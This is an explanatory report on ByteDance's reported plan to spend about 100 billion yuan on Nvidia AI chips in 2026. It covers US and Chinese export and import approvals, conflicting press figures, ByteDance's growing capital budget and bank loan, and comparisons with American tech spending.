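# ByteDance's reported plan to spend 100 billion yuan on Nvidia AI chips in 2026

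## What are ByteDance, Nvidia's AI chips and US export licences?

On 31 December 2025 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, planned to spend about 100 billion yuan (14.3 billion dollars) on AI chips from the American company Nvidia in 2026. The plan depended on Nvidia being free to sell its H200 chip in China. Far fewer chips arrived than the plan implied. The US government licensed 75,000 Nvidia chips for ByteDance, but according to press reports about 10,000 had been delivered by August 2026. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

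### ByteDance's business

Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded ByteDance in Beijing in 2012. Their first lasting success was Toutiao, a news app whose software chose stories to suit each reader. They then applied the same method to short videos, launching Douyin in China in 2016 and TikTok abroad in 2017. Douyin still brings in most of the revenue. The overseas share, mainly from TikTok, had passed 30% by the first half of 2026, according to the newspaper 信報財經新聞 (Hong Kong Economic Journal) in *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%* (2026).

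ByteDance came late to chatbots, launching Doubao, its counterpart to ChatGPT, in August 2023. It gained ground only after senior managers pressed staff in 2024 to work harder, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026). Doubao is now China's most popular chatbot, and its daily users had passed 200 million by September 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). ByteDance also has a video generator, Seedance. Zhang recently set the AI team the goal of competing with the leading American laboratories within three years.

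Other businesses can use the same technology through Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud unit, which rents out computing power and charges for use of the Doubao models (the AI systems behind the Doubao chatbot). ByteDance's sales of large AI models had reached an annual rate of 4 billion dollars by July 2026, according to Li (2026) in *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate*.

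ByteDance is not publicly listed and does not publish full accounts, so most of what is known about its finances comes from anonymous sources who have seen internal figures and spoken to reporters. By such accounts, its 2025 revenue was about $200 billion and its net profit was $42 billion, though another estimate puts revenue at $186 billion. Three such sources told The Information, for *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, that profit in the first half of 2026 fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion as the company spent more on AI. Revenue rose by around 30% over the same period.

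Estimates of ByteDance's value vary widely. In November 2026 the company offered to buy back shares at a price that implied a value of about 400 billion dollars, while CapLight, a firm that tracks private share trades, had estimated 630 billion. ByteDance has also proposed moving its deadline for either going public or letting outside investors sell back their whole stakes to December 2030, so full accounts may be years away.

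The Nvidia plan was large but affordable, at about a third of ByteDance's 2025 profit. It was also more than three times what the company's AI models were earning per year by mid-2026, so revenue from advertising and online shopping would have had to cover most of the cost.

Nearly everything ByteDance offers uses computing power each time somebody opens it. Douyin ranks videos afresh for each user, and Doubao generates its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In June 2026 Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, said that the Doubao models were handling more than 180 trillion tokens a day, 1,500 times as many as two years earlier and over ten times as many as one year earlier. The Chinese financial daily 证券时报 (Securities Times), in *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), also reported that Volcano Engine had 49.5% of all use of large models on China's public clouds in 2025. That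 share comes to about 2.6 trillion tokens a day. If the two counts are comparable, which is not certain, most of the load came from ByteDance's own apps rather than its cloud customers.

### What an AI chip does

In computing terms, an AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Using it mostly means multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results, and most of the multiplications can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor has a modest number of powerful cores suited to varied tasks, while an AI chip, or accelerator, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that carry out the same operation at once. Nvidia's accelerators developed from its graphics processing units (GPUs), which it first built to draw images in video games, a task that can also be split into many simultaneous calculations.

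Engineers use these chips for two kinds of work, and much of the argument over exports depends on the difference between them. The first, training, creates a model. The software takes a passage of text, has the model predict the next token, measures the error, works out how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A large model does not fit on one chip, so thousands of chips share the work for weeks or months and constantly exchange results. If the links between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle.

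Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change its weights. A single request may occupy one chip or a handful, but the chip has to fetch weights from memory again for each new token, so memory speed often limits response speed more than arithmetic does. A chip with weak arithmetic but fast memory can therefore be quite good for running a chatbot even if it is a poor choice for training. The cost of running a model also grows with use, and it is continuous for a company with Doubao's traffic.

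Buyers prefer Nvidia's chips partly for their raw speed and partly for their memory, connections and software. The best of them carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data very quickly. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes HBM as critical for AI. Nvidia also makes NVLink, a fast connection between chips that matters most in training. Programmers have built AI systems on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, since the 2000s, and to move code tuned for CUDA to another maker's chip, they have to adapt it, test it and recover the lost speed. A large company can do that, but it takes engineers' time, and a rival chip that looks equal on paper may be slower in practice for a good while.

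Buying such chips is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that last, such as servers and buildings. The buyer pays at the start but spreads the cost over several years when it calculates its profit. Rent for chips in another company's data centre is a running cost. A capital budget leaves out this rent, so it can understate how much computing a company uses.

### Who decides whether a chip may leave for China

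The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced chips are an example. GAO, the US government's auditor, lists AI, medical devices and weapons among their applications. For some goods and destinations, the seller needs an export licence, which is the government's permission to ship a stated quantity of a controlled product to a named buyer. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

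The requirement also covers chips made abroad with American technology. Nvidia therefore needs BIS's permission to send its AI chips to China, even though a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them.

Before 2022, most technology trade with China did not need a US export licence. BIS focused on particular Chinese companies, most notably the telecoms maker Huawei, which it placed on its Entity List of restricted buyers. Karen Sutter's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how this changed in October 2022, when BIS began restricting whole classes of chip for the entire country. The new rules could therefore affect ByteDance whether or not it was on the Entity List.

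### The controls from October 2022 to November 2025

BIS announced the first broad limits on 7 October 2022, according to *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024), a brief from the trade association WITA. Officials wanted to preserve the American lead in advanced chips and slow China's progress in AI and other computing, including for defence. They were particularly worried about "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting commercial technology to military use. The limits covered Nvidia's two leading AI chips of the time, the A100 and the H100.

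Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions for China that fell just under the limits. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that combined high computing power with a fast connection to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connection. On the A800, it cut the speed of this connection, called NVLink, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The chips' computing power was largely unchanged, and they were still powerful enough for training AI models. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

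A year later, in October 2023, BIS closed that gap. It began to judge chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, and by performance density, which relates that power to the chip's size. Slowing the connection no longer helped, so Nvidia had to reduce computing power. In November 2023 it announced three more chips for China, of which the H20 became the most important. The H20 is an H100 with fewer working cores, but Nvidia gave it fast memory and designed it with inference, or running trained models, in mind. Although it was much weaker for training, it suited ByteDance, which had a popular chatbot to run. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese makers of AI chips needed, but Nvidia could still sell the H20 there.

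In 2025 US policy on the H20 reversed twice within months. In April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip, which halted sales. (The Congressional Research Service cites a company filing of 9 April for this, although its table of dates puts the control in May.) The same table lists a BIS licence in July, while the main text dates the approval to August and adds that the US government would take 15% of the proceeds. August is the better date for the licences, because the text relies on news reports from that month that they had been issued. Sutter raised two legal questions for Congress about the 15% share, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licences. Some members of Congress objected to the sale itself.

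By then the obstacle had become the Chinese government. At the end of July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it called security concerns about the H20. In August Bloomberg reported that the authorities were urging Chinese firms to avoid the chip. In September the Cyberspace Administration in effect blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. The same month China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of its approval for a takeover in 2020. Those terms obliged Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers, who could buy a year's worth of its GPUs at a time.

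The Chinese government's motives are unclear. Sutter suggests that it may have been bargaining, using the security complaint to press for technical disclosures and better chips than the H20. The antitrust case fits that reading fairly well, since it concerned Nvidia's duty to supply. But Chinese policy had aimed at self-reliance in chips for years, and a government that wanted companies to buy from Huawei would also have told them not to buy the H20. Officials could have had both motives, and they did not have to choose between them while the only American chip on offer was a weak one.

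The effect on sales is clearer than the motive. In November 2025, Nvidia reported that it had sold only about $50 million worth of H20 chips in the quarter ending in late October, months after it regained permission to export them.

By late 2025, a US export licence from BIS was no longer enough for Nvidia to sell its AI chips to ByteDance in mainland China. ByteDance also needed import approval, the Chinese government's permission to bring the chips into the country. Either government could refuse after the other had agreed.

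## What did the press report about the 100 billion yuan, and how reliable was it?

The figure of 100 billion yuan comes from a single article by Wency Chen in the South China Morning Post, published on 31 December 2025. Chen attributed it to people familiar with the matter, as de Sa-Mota noted in *AI Daily* (2026), a news round-up for investors. According to a Reuters summary of the article by Gnaneshwar Rajan the same day, ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia's AI chips in 2026, up from roughly 85 billion in 2025, if Nvidia could sell its H200 in China. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report.

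The American Bazaar, a US news site, gave a longer summary of the article and kept two more qualifications, that the budget was "subject to change" and that the Chinese government had not yet approved any H200 purchases. The site also described the money as part of ByteDance's AI capital spending plan, which implies buying chips rather than renting them. Neither summary includes a comment from ByteDance or Nvidia.

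It is unclear whose permission the sources had in mind in the condition about the H200. The Daily Star's *ByteDance plans $14 billion AI chip purchase from Nvidia* attributed the condition to US export restrictions, while the website The Gentle Light wrote that the purchases depended on Beijing. By late December President Trump had already said that he was easing the US controls on the H200, so Beijing's approval was more clearly the one still missing.

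Rajan's wording also leaves unclear how much of the money depended on that permission. ByteDance may have planned to spend far less than 100 billion yuan unless it could import H200s. Or it may have planned to spend about 85 billion on Nvidia chips regardless, using them abroad if necessary, and to add 15 billion if the H200 became available.

### The Financial Times report a week earlier

The Financial Times had published its own account of ByteDance's 2026 budget on 22 December (23 December in Asia), citing two people familiar with the plans. The fullest paraphrase is *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* (Zhang and Xing, EqualOcean). It reports that ByteDance had set aside 85 billion yuan for AI processors, within a preliminary capital budget of 160 billion, but did not know whether it could get Nvidia chips. ByteDance did not respond to a request for comment.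 Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report either, according to *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026* (Shah, 2025).

The same two people described a trial order of 20,000 H200s at about $20,000 each. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that ByteDance wanted to check how reliably Nvidia could supply the chips and how well they performed, and would place the order only if the two governments allowed the sales. The order would have cost about $400 million, or 2.8 billion yuan, which is about 3% of the 85 billion yuan for processors.

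ByteDance's trial order was larger relative to Nvidia's supply. TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly to Boost 2026 AI Spend to $23B* cited a Reuters report that Nvidia would fill the first Chinese orders with 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock. The trial alone would have taken between a quarter and a half of those chips.

The sources added that ByteDance's capital expenditure in 2026 could rise significantly if it could buy H200s without restriction, but they did not say by how much. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) reported that ByteDance expected to lease more data centres abroad as a fallback.

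### Two meanings of 85 billion yuan

Both newspapers printed the figure of 85 billion yuan, nine days apart, but they applied it to different spending. The Financial Times reported it as ByteDance's 2026 budget for AI processors from all suppliers. The South China Morning Post reported it as the amount ByteDance spent, or meant to spend, on Nvidia chips alone in 2025.

The two figures could both be right if ByteDance planned to spend 85 billion yuan on processors while access to Nvidia stayed uncertain, and 100 billion if it could get the H200. The Financial Times's sources expected spending to rise if the H200 became available, and the South China Morning Post attached the same condition to the higher figure. *ByteDance plans US$14B Nvidia H200 chip purchase in 2026* (Yang and Chen) reported that the 100 billion yuan was for AI chips, "primarily" from Nvidia. If that is the correct scope,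 the two figures cover nearly the same spending and are consistent with each other.

The two reports fit together less well if the whole 100 billion was for Nvidia, because ByteDance was planning to buy from Huawei too. Two days before the South China Morning Post article, TechNode (2025) relayed a Chinese report that ByteDance would buy more than 40 billion yuan of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026. Subtracting that from the Financial Times's 85 billion leaves at most 45 billion for Nvidia and all other suppliers. Spending on Nvidia would then have had to more than double to reach 100 billion, and Nvidia and Huawei together would have taken 140 billion of a 160 billion yuan budget that also had to cover other equipment and buildings. ByteDance would have had to cut the Huawei purchase or raise the total. The Financial Times's sources did allow for a higher total, so the base-budget reading is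 still possible, but the increase would have been much larger than 15 billion yuan.

ByteDance may instead have revised its budget between the two articles. Both accounts described the numbers as provisional, and the company did raise its plans later. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported that by May 2026 the company intended to spend more than 200 billion yuan that year. But none of the accounts of the December article mentions a revision, and Trump had announced the easing of restrictions on the H200 before the first article came out. A revision would also explain only why the 2026 figure rose, not why 85 billion became a figure for 2025.

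A mix-up would explain that. A source or a journalist may have mistakenly used the 85 billion yuan planned for 2026 as the baseline figure for 2025. The main evidence is that the same number appeared twice in nine days. This is suggestive but weak, since a company unsure of its supply might well budget the same amount for 2026 as it had spent in 2025, and ByteDance's total capital budget was growing only slightly, from 150 to 160 billion yuan. It therefore matters whether 85 billion is a believable figure for 2025.

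### Could ByteDance have spent 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025?

85 billion yuan was about $12 billion at the late December 2025 exchange rate. Nvidia's sales in mainland China were largely blocked after April that year, so ByteDance would have had to spend much of this money early in the year or outside the country.

ByteDance tried to buy early. *Chinese firms place $16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* (Priyanka.G, 2025), which summarises a report by The Information, says ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20 chips in the first three months of 2025. The South China Morning Post reported that April that many of the orders were for an upgraded H20 with the faster memory of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. ByteDance was already the largest buyer of the H20, according to the financial news site Invezz (2025).

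Nvidia did not deliver everything its customers had ordered. When the US government imposed the licence requirement in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. It earned only about $60 million from H20s under the licences granted in August, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis* in its annual report. Nearly all the H20s that ByteDance bought directly from Nvidia's supply chain in 2025 must therefore have left Nvidia in the first three and a half months of the year.

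Chips for data centres abroad could have made up much of the rest. The Information reported in December 2024 that ByteDance planned to spend up to $7 billion on Nvidia chips outside China, according to Invezz. If ByteDance spent all of that in 2025, it would have needed about $5 billion of H20s to reach $12 billion. That is a little under a third of the $16 billion that Chinese companies ordered, a believable share for the largest buyer. It is less clear whether Nvidia could have delivered that many to one customer before the April halt.

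A second plan from the start of the year gives a lower figure. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance would spend 87.2 billion yuan on AI infrastructure that year. Inside Telecom's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Plans to Spend $12 bln on AI Chips* put the part for chips in China at 40 billion yuan. Verdict, a business technology site, reported that about 60% of that would go to Chinese suppliers, which would have left about 16 billion for Nvidia. The remaining 47 billion of the 87.2 billion was for expanding training capacity overseas with advanced Nvidia chips. Even if all the overseas money went on chips, Nvidia would have received about 63 billion yuan, well short of 85 billion.

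However, the total in that January plan is very close to the 85 billion yuan that the South China Morning Post reported for 2025. A source may also have confused the figures by remembering the total and forgetting that it included Chinese suppliers. But ByteDance spent much more in 2025 than the January plan called for, and its spending on Nvidia may have grown as well.

Nvidia's accounts neither confirm the figure nor rule it out. In the year to 25 January 2026, the company earned $19.7 billion from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong, down from $25.0 billion the year before, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. ByteDance's supposed $12 billion would be about 62% of that. This is a lot for one buyer, but ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025 and hoarded them for fear that Washington would cut off supply, according to three people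 with direct knowledge of the purchases cited in Liu's *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*.

The comparison is also loose because Nvidia sorts its revenue by where its customer is headquartered, and that customer may not be the company that uses the chips. If ByteDance bought servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, Nvidia could have counted the chips inside them as a sale to Taiwan. ByteDance's payment would also have covered the rest of the server and the manufacturer's margin, so ByteDance could have spent more than Nvidia received for the chips.

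Rent could explain the gap more easily. In December 2026, Reuters reported on Chinese companies' Nvidia budgets for the following year. The copy in ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) describes Tencent's budget as money for "renting and buying" Nvidia chips and related hardware. If the sources on ByteDance also counted rent, 85 billion yuan would be an unremarkable figure for 2025. But The American Bazaar placed the Nvidia money inside a capital budget, which would leave out rent, so this explanation works only if the sources used the word "budget" loosely.

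The Daily Star described the 85 billion as an estimate of what ByteDance had "allocated" for 2025, which may differ from what it paid. An allocation made in January could have included H20s that Nvidia then couldn't deliver because of the April licence requirement.

So 85 billion yuan is a possible figure for 2025, but only if it includes many chips outside China, rent, or orders that Nvidia never filled. That weakens the South China Morning Post's comparison, because the apparent 18% rise, from 85 to 100 billion yuan, would compare a year of purchases largely abroad with a plan that depended on importing H200s into China. On balance, the Financial Times's version of the 85 billion is safer to use, because it fits the rest of the budget the newspaper described and needs no special assumptions about 2025. The 100 billion is best taken as a rough upper figure for a year in which ByteDance could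 buy H200s freely.

### How good was the sourcing?

Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources, as most accounts of ByteDance's finances do. The Financial Times at least gave the number of its sources, and a later article supports part of what they said. In May 2026, two people told Feng, at the South China Morning Post, that late in 2025 ByteDance had discussed a preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan of AI capital expenditure. They may have been the same people who spoke to the Financial Times, so their account is weaker evidence than a document would be. It also supports only the total, so the figure of 100 billion for Nvidia still depends on the original article. Alibaba, which competes with ByteDance in AI and cloud computing, owned the South China Morning Post in 2025. That is a reason for some care, but not evidence that the figure was wrong.

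Earlier reports about ByteDance's budget had a mixed record. In January 2025, the Financial Times reported a figure of 87.2 billion yuan. The same week, The Standard's *ByteDance plans 150 billion yuan capex in 2025 mostly on AI* cited two people briefed on the matter who put it at more than 150 billion. ByteDance did not respond to questions about the higher figure. It rejected the lower one, saying "The anonymously sourced information about our plan is incorrect," but did not say which part was wrong. By December, the Financial Times's sources put the 2025 total at about 150 billion. The two January reports may have measured different things, since one covered AI infrastructure and the other all capital expenditure. A similar difference in scope could also explain the two meanings of 85 billion yuan.

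A company may not buy what it plans to, even when the plan is reported accurately. The Standard quoted people who expected Huawei to be among the main beneficiaries of ByteDance's spending in 2025, along with Nvidia and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. But ByteDance had bought almost nothing from Huawei by the end of that year, according to TechNode. The 2026 Nvidia plan was even less certain because it needed approval from two governments.

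### How a conditional budget became an order

The only H200 order either newspaper reported was the trial order of 20,000 chips, which ByteDance had not yet placed. The 100 billion yuan was a budget, about 36 times what the trial order would cost. Many outlets blurred the difference between the budget and an order when they repeated the story.

Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI* mentioned that the company was betting on Beijing's approval. But it assigned the whole 100 billion yuan to H200s, while the Reuters summary referred to Nvidia's AI chips in general. It also wrote that ByteDance "spent" 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025, presenting a doubtful estimate as a completed purchase. Yang and Chen kept the H200 condition in their text, under a headline about a $14 billion H200 purchase. BTW Media's opening said that ByteDance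 expected to spend around $14 billion and omitted the condition.

Other retellings attributed the plans to ByteDance itself. SiliconANGLE's article on the Financial Times report opened by saying that ByteDance "has revealed plans", then explained that the information came from two unnamed people. The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* wrote that the company had "said" it would invest 85 billion yuan. It also called the chips CPUs, which are ordinary computer processors. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC wrote that ByteDance had "announced" the Huawei purchase, although the figure for that purchase also came from anonymous sources.

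## How did the Nvidia plan fit into ByteDance's 160 billion yuan budget?

At the end of December 2025, ByteDance planned 160 billion yuan of capital expenditure for 2026, and spending 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips would have used 62.5% of it. Within five months, the company was discussing a budget about three times as large, of which 100 billion yuan would have been roughly a fifth.

### What the 160 billion yuan would have paid for

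The preliminary budget was worth about $22.7 billion at the time, according to Shah, and was about 7% larger than the 150 billion yuan reported for 2025. ByteDance spent 80 billion yuan on AI assets in 2024, according to the Chinese business journalist 丁 (2026) in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. If the 2024 and 2025 figures cover the same things, spending nearly doubled in 2025, and the 2026 budget meant much slower growth.

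The 85 billion yuan for AI processors was 53% of the 2026 budget, a share that Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* rounded to half. That left 75 billion for everything else. If ByteDance had spent 100 billion on Nvidia chips within the same total, only 60 billion would have remained. If it had instead raised the budget by 15 billion to cover the difference, the total would have been 175 billion and Nvidia's share 57%.

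The other spending was necessary because AI chips need supporting equipment to work. They sit in servers with ordinary processors, memory and storage. Switches and optical cables connect the servers, and the data centre needs transformers, backup generators and cooling. The electricity itself is a running cost. The trade publication Capacity (2025) described the budget as money for the hardware and facilities that AI models need, including data centres. None of the accounts of the Financial Times report breaks down the 75 billion.

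ByteDance planned to spend about half of its 2025 budget abroad, mainly on data centres and networking equipment, according to two people cited by The Standard. A similar split in 2026 would have left about 80 billion yuan for China, less than the 100 billion yuan planned for Nvidia chips. ByteDance would then have had to move money from overseas projects to China, count some chips for use abroad towards the 100 billion, or increase the budget.

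### Why rent may not appear in the budget

The Standard reported in December 2025 that ByteDance was also spending billions of dollars on leases overseas. Rent for chips or data centres usually stays out of a capital budget, but if ByteDance installs its own servers in a leased data centre, those servers count as capital expenditure.

Accounting rules make an exception for some long leases, which a company must record as if it had bought the asset with borrowed money. Some companies, including Microsoft, count these leases in the capital expenditure they announce, but others don't. ByteDance's practice is unknown, so the 160 billion yuan is best read as a minimum for its planned spending on computing. Leasing abroad was ByteDance's fallback, so if the Nvidia plan had failed, spending could have moved out of the capital budget without reducing the number of Nvidia chips the company used.

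### How the budget grew in 2026

In the first revision, which Feng reported on 9 May 2026, ByteDance raised the budget to more than 200 billion yuan. At the time, 200 billion yuan was about $29.4 billion, according to *ByteDance (字节跳动) Raises 2026 AI Infrastructure Budget to 200 Billion RMB* (Zhang, 2026). One of Feng's two sources attributed the increase to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and the rising price of memory chips. Some of the extra 40 billion yuan would therefore have covered higher prices rather than more computing, but Feng's sources did not say how much.

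They did say that a larger share of the budget would go to Chinese AI chips, which is hard to reconcile with an unchanged Nvidia plan. If ByteDance still meant to spend 53% of its budget on AI processors, it had about 106 billion yuan for them, and spending 100 billion on Nvidia chips would have left only about 6 billion for Chinese suppliers. So either processors now took up much more than 53% of the budget, or ByteDance had already cut its planned spending on Nvidia chips. The second is more likely, because the Chinese government had still not let companies import the H200.

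The Financial Times's sources thought the budget might rise substantially if ByteDance could buy H200s freely. By May it had risen by at least a quarter without H200s, so the increase evidently did not depend on them.

On 27 May, Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported a much larger figure, citing people familiar with the matter who said ByteDance was discussing capital expenditure of up to $70 billion in 2026. They also mentioned a possible $100 billion in 2027. The newsletter Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* gave the range behind the $70 billion figure as 400 to 500 billion yuan, or $59 billion to $74 billion, and the Chinese technology site DoNews gave the same range in yuan. At that exchange rate, $70 billion was about 474 billion yuan.

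The table compares the original 100 billion yuan with each of these totals, using the exchange rate of the time.

| Reported | Capital expenditure | In the other currency | 100 billion yuan as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (Shah) | 160 billion yuan for 2026 | $22.7 billion | 62.5% |
| 9 May 2026 (Feng) | more than 200 billion yuan for 2026 | more than $29.4 billion | less than 50% |
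| 27 May 2026 (Bloomberg Law) | up to $70 billion for 2026 | about 474 billion yuan | about 21% |
| 27 May 2026 (Asia Tech Review) | possibly $100 billion for 2027 | about 677 billion yuan | about 15% |

The last row is only for scale, since the Nvidia plan covered 2026 alone. The shares also assume that the 100 billion yuan stayed the same while the budget grew. If ByteDance had kept 62.5% of its spending for Nvidia, its planned Nvidia spending would have risen to 125 billion yuan under the first revision and almost 300 billion under the second. There is no sign that it did. GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*, for example, cited the December figure for Nvidia alongside the $70 billion and gave no newer one.

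### Was the $70 billion a plan?

The budget seems to have more than doubled in the 18 days between the two May reports, partly because Feng's sources gave a minimum for planned spending, while Bloomberg's gave a maximum for spending under discussion. Asia Tech Review went further than Bloomberg, writing that ByteDance had "committed" to the higher spending.

*ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI*, Simonetta's article in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, spread the $70 billion over 2026 and 2027, which is probably a mistake. That split would give $35 billion a year, or about 237 billion yuan, and so would closely match the report of "more than 200 billion". But Simonetta was citing Bloomberg, which gave the $70 billion as spending for "this year". A later Bloomberg report, relayed in August by the Chinese news service 鞭牛士 in *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), also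 gave separate figures for the two years.

In the August report, ByteDance was still only considering $70 billion for 2026. It had discussed $100 billion for 2027 if the economy and its business held up. On 3 September, *字节跳动将获得约296亿美元银团贷款* (2026), from the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经), again reported that the company was considering up to $70 billion. No newer figure seems to have come out between then and early December. With a third of the year left and no reported decision, ByteDance may well have ended up below $70 billion. The last amount that sources described as planned was more than 200 billion yuan.

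### How much had ByteDance spent in 2025?

Bloomberg's sources also said that $70 billion would be more than double what ByteDance spent in 2025. "More than double" is an odd description if the company spent 150 billion yuan (about $21 billion) that year, because $70 billion is more than three times that amount.

The most likely explanation is that ByteDance spent more than 150 billion yuan in 2025. Asia Tech Review put the total at around $25 billion, or about 175 billion yuan at the December exchange rate. The range of 400 to 500 billion yuan would then be 2.3 to 2.9 times the 2025 total, which fits "more than double" quite well. The higher total is believable because the January 2025 budget was for "over" 150 billion yuan and the Financial Times's figure dates from before the end of the year.

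Bloomberg may also have counted more kinds of spending. SiliconANGLE described the 150 billion yuan as spending on AI infrastructure, while a figure for all capital expenditure would include offices, warehouses and servers for other purposes. Some long leases could also account for a few billion dollars. Both explanations could be true, and neither changes the December comparison very much. But if ByteDance spent 175 billion yuan in 2025, the 160 billion yuan budget would have been a cut of about 9%. ByteDance might have planned a cut if it expected trouble getting chips, but the Financial Times's sources described an increase, so they were presumably comparing the budget with a lower figure for 2025.

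### How ByteDance could pay for it

ByteDance could easily afford the December budget. It equaled about 11% of the company's 2025 revenue and less than half of its profit, which Bloomberg put at roughly $50 billion. Bloomberg's sources expected that profit to cover much of the larger $70 billion budget as well. It would have paid for about 70% of that budget if ByteDance had spent it on nothing else.

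Reports of ByteDance's 2025 profit vary widely, however. Other accounts put it at $42 billion. In April 2026, Yicai reported that net profit had fallen by more than 70% because of AI spending. 丁 calculated that this would leave a little over $9 billion, down from about $33 billion in 2024. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, disputed the report. He said that the operating margin had slipped slightly in the second half of 2025, and that revenue and profit had both grown, excluding changes in the cost of preferred shares and staff options.

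His reply suggests how all three figures could have come from real accounts. ByteDance's outside investors may eventually be able to sell their shares back to the company. Accounting rules can treat such shares as a debt that grows with the company's value, and the company has to record that growth as a loss. ByteDance's value rose a great deal in 2025. A large loss of this kind would have reduced its net profit without taking any cash out of the business. The $42 billion and $50 billion figures are therefore more useful for judging what ByteDance could spend on chips, though it is unclear why they differ.

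ByteDance made a $20 billion profit on revenue of $120 billion in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026), citing The Information. Its net profit margin was about 16.7%, down from 21% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). Since revenue rose by about 30% while profit fell slightly, ByteDance's costs must have grown by around 40% in a year.

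Little of that increase can have come from equipment bought in 2026, because companies spread the cost of such purchases over several years. If ByteDance spent $70 billion and wrote it off evenly over five years, its profit would be $14 billion lower each year. The 2026 budget would reduce profits mostly from 2027 on. Zhang Yiming, the founder, seems prepared for this. According to 丁, he said that ByteDance should be willing to sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals, although he was talking about how to develop models, not the capital budget.

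At the pace of the first half, ByteDance would earn about $40 billion in 2026, which is $30 billion less than the highest figure under discussion. In June it began talking to banks about borrowing $20 billion. By August the banks had offered more than $30 billion, and by early September ByteDance had settled on $29.6 billion (198.6 billion yuan). The syndicated loan, which a group of banks provides together, would be Asia's second-largest in dollars that year, after a $40 billion loan to the Japanese investment company SoftBank. ByteDance's previous syndicated loan, in 2024, was for $10.8 billion.

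The loan nearly matches the gap, but that may be a coincidence. Profit is only a rough guide to a company's available cash, and ByteDance told the banks it wanted the money mainly for general corporate purposes, which could include buying chips and data centres, repaying older debts or buying back shares. ByteDance also had savings and other sources of cash. In March, for instance, it agreed to sell its games studio Moonton to the Saudi company Savvy Games Group for more than $6 billion.

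The loan's terms show that lenders were not worried about the spending. It runs for three years, with an option to extend to five, and the initial interest rate is 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. ByteDance had paid 0.85 points above SOFR on its earlier offshore loan. The difference would save about $50 million a year on a loan of this size. *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) also highlights the lower margin. On 3 September, however, the banks were still confirming their shares and nobody had signed the agreement.

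The loan alone would have covered the Nvidia plan twice. Borrowing in dollars would also have been convenient, since Nvidia prices its chips in dollars. A shortage of money therefore does not explain why so few chips arrived.

### Comparison with American companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $725 billion between them in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. That total equals the sum of the top figures in each company's range: about $200 billion for Amazon, $190 billion each for Microsoft and Alphabet, and $145 billion for Meta. ByteDance's $70 billion is also a maximum.

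ByteDance's 160 billion yuan budget was about 3% of that sum. The budget of more than 200 billion yuan, which The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* called modest by American standards, was about 4%. In 2025 ByteDance had spent 5% or 6% of what the four companies spent, depending on which figure for that year is right, so it would have fallen further behind under either budget. Only the $70 billion, at almost 10%, would have narrowed the gap, and ByteDance would still have spent about half as much as Meta, the smallest spender of the four.

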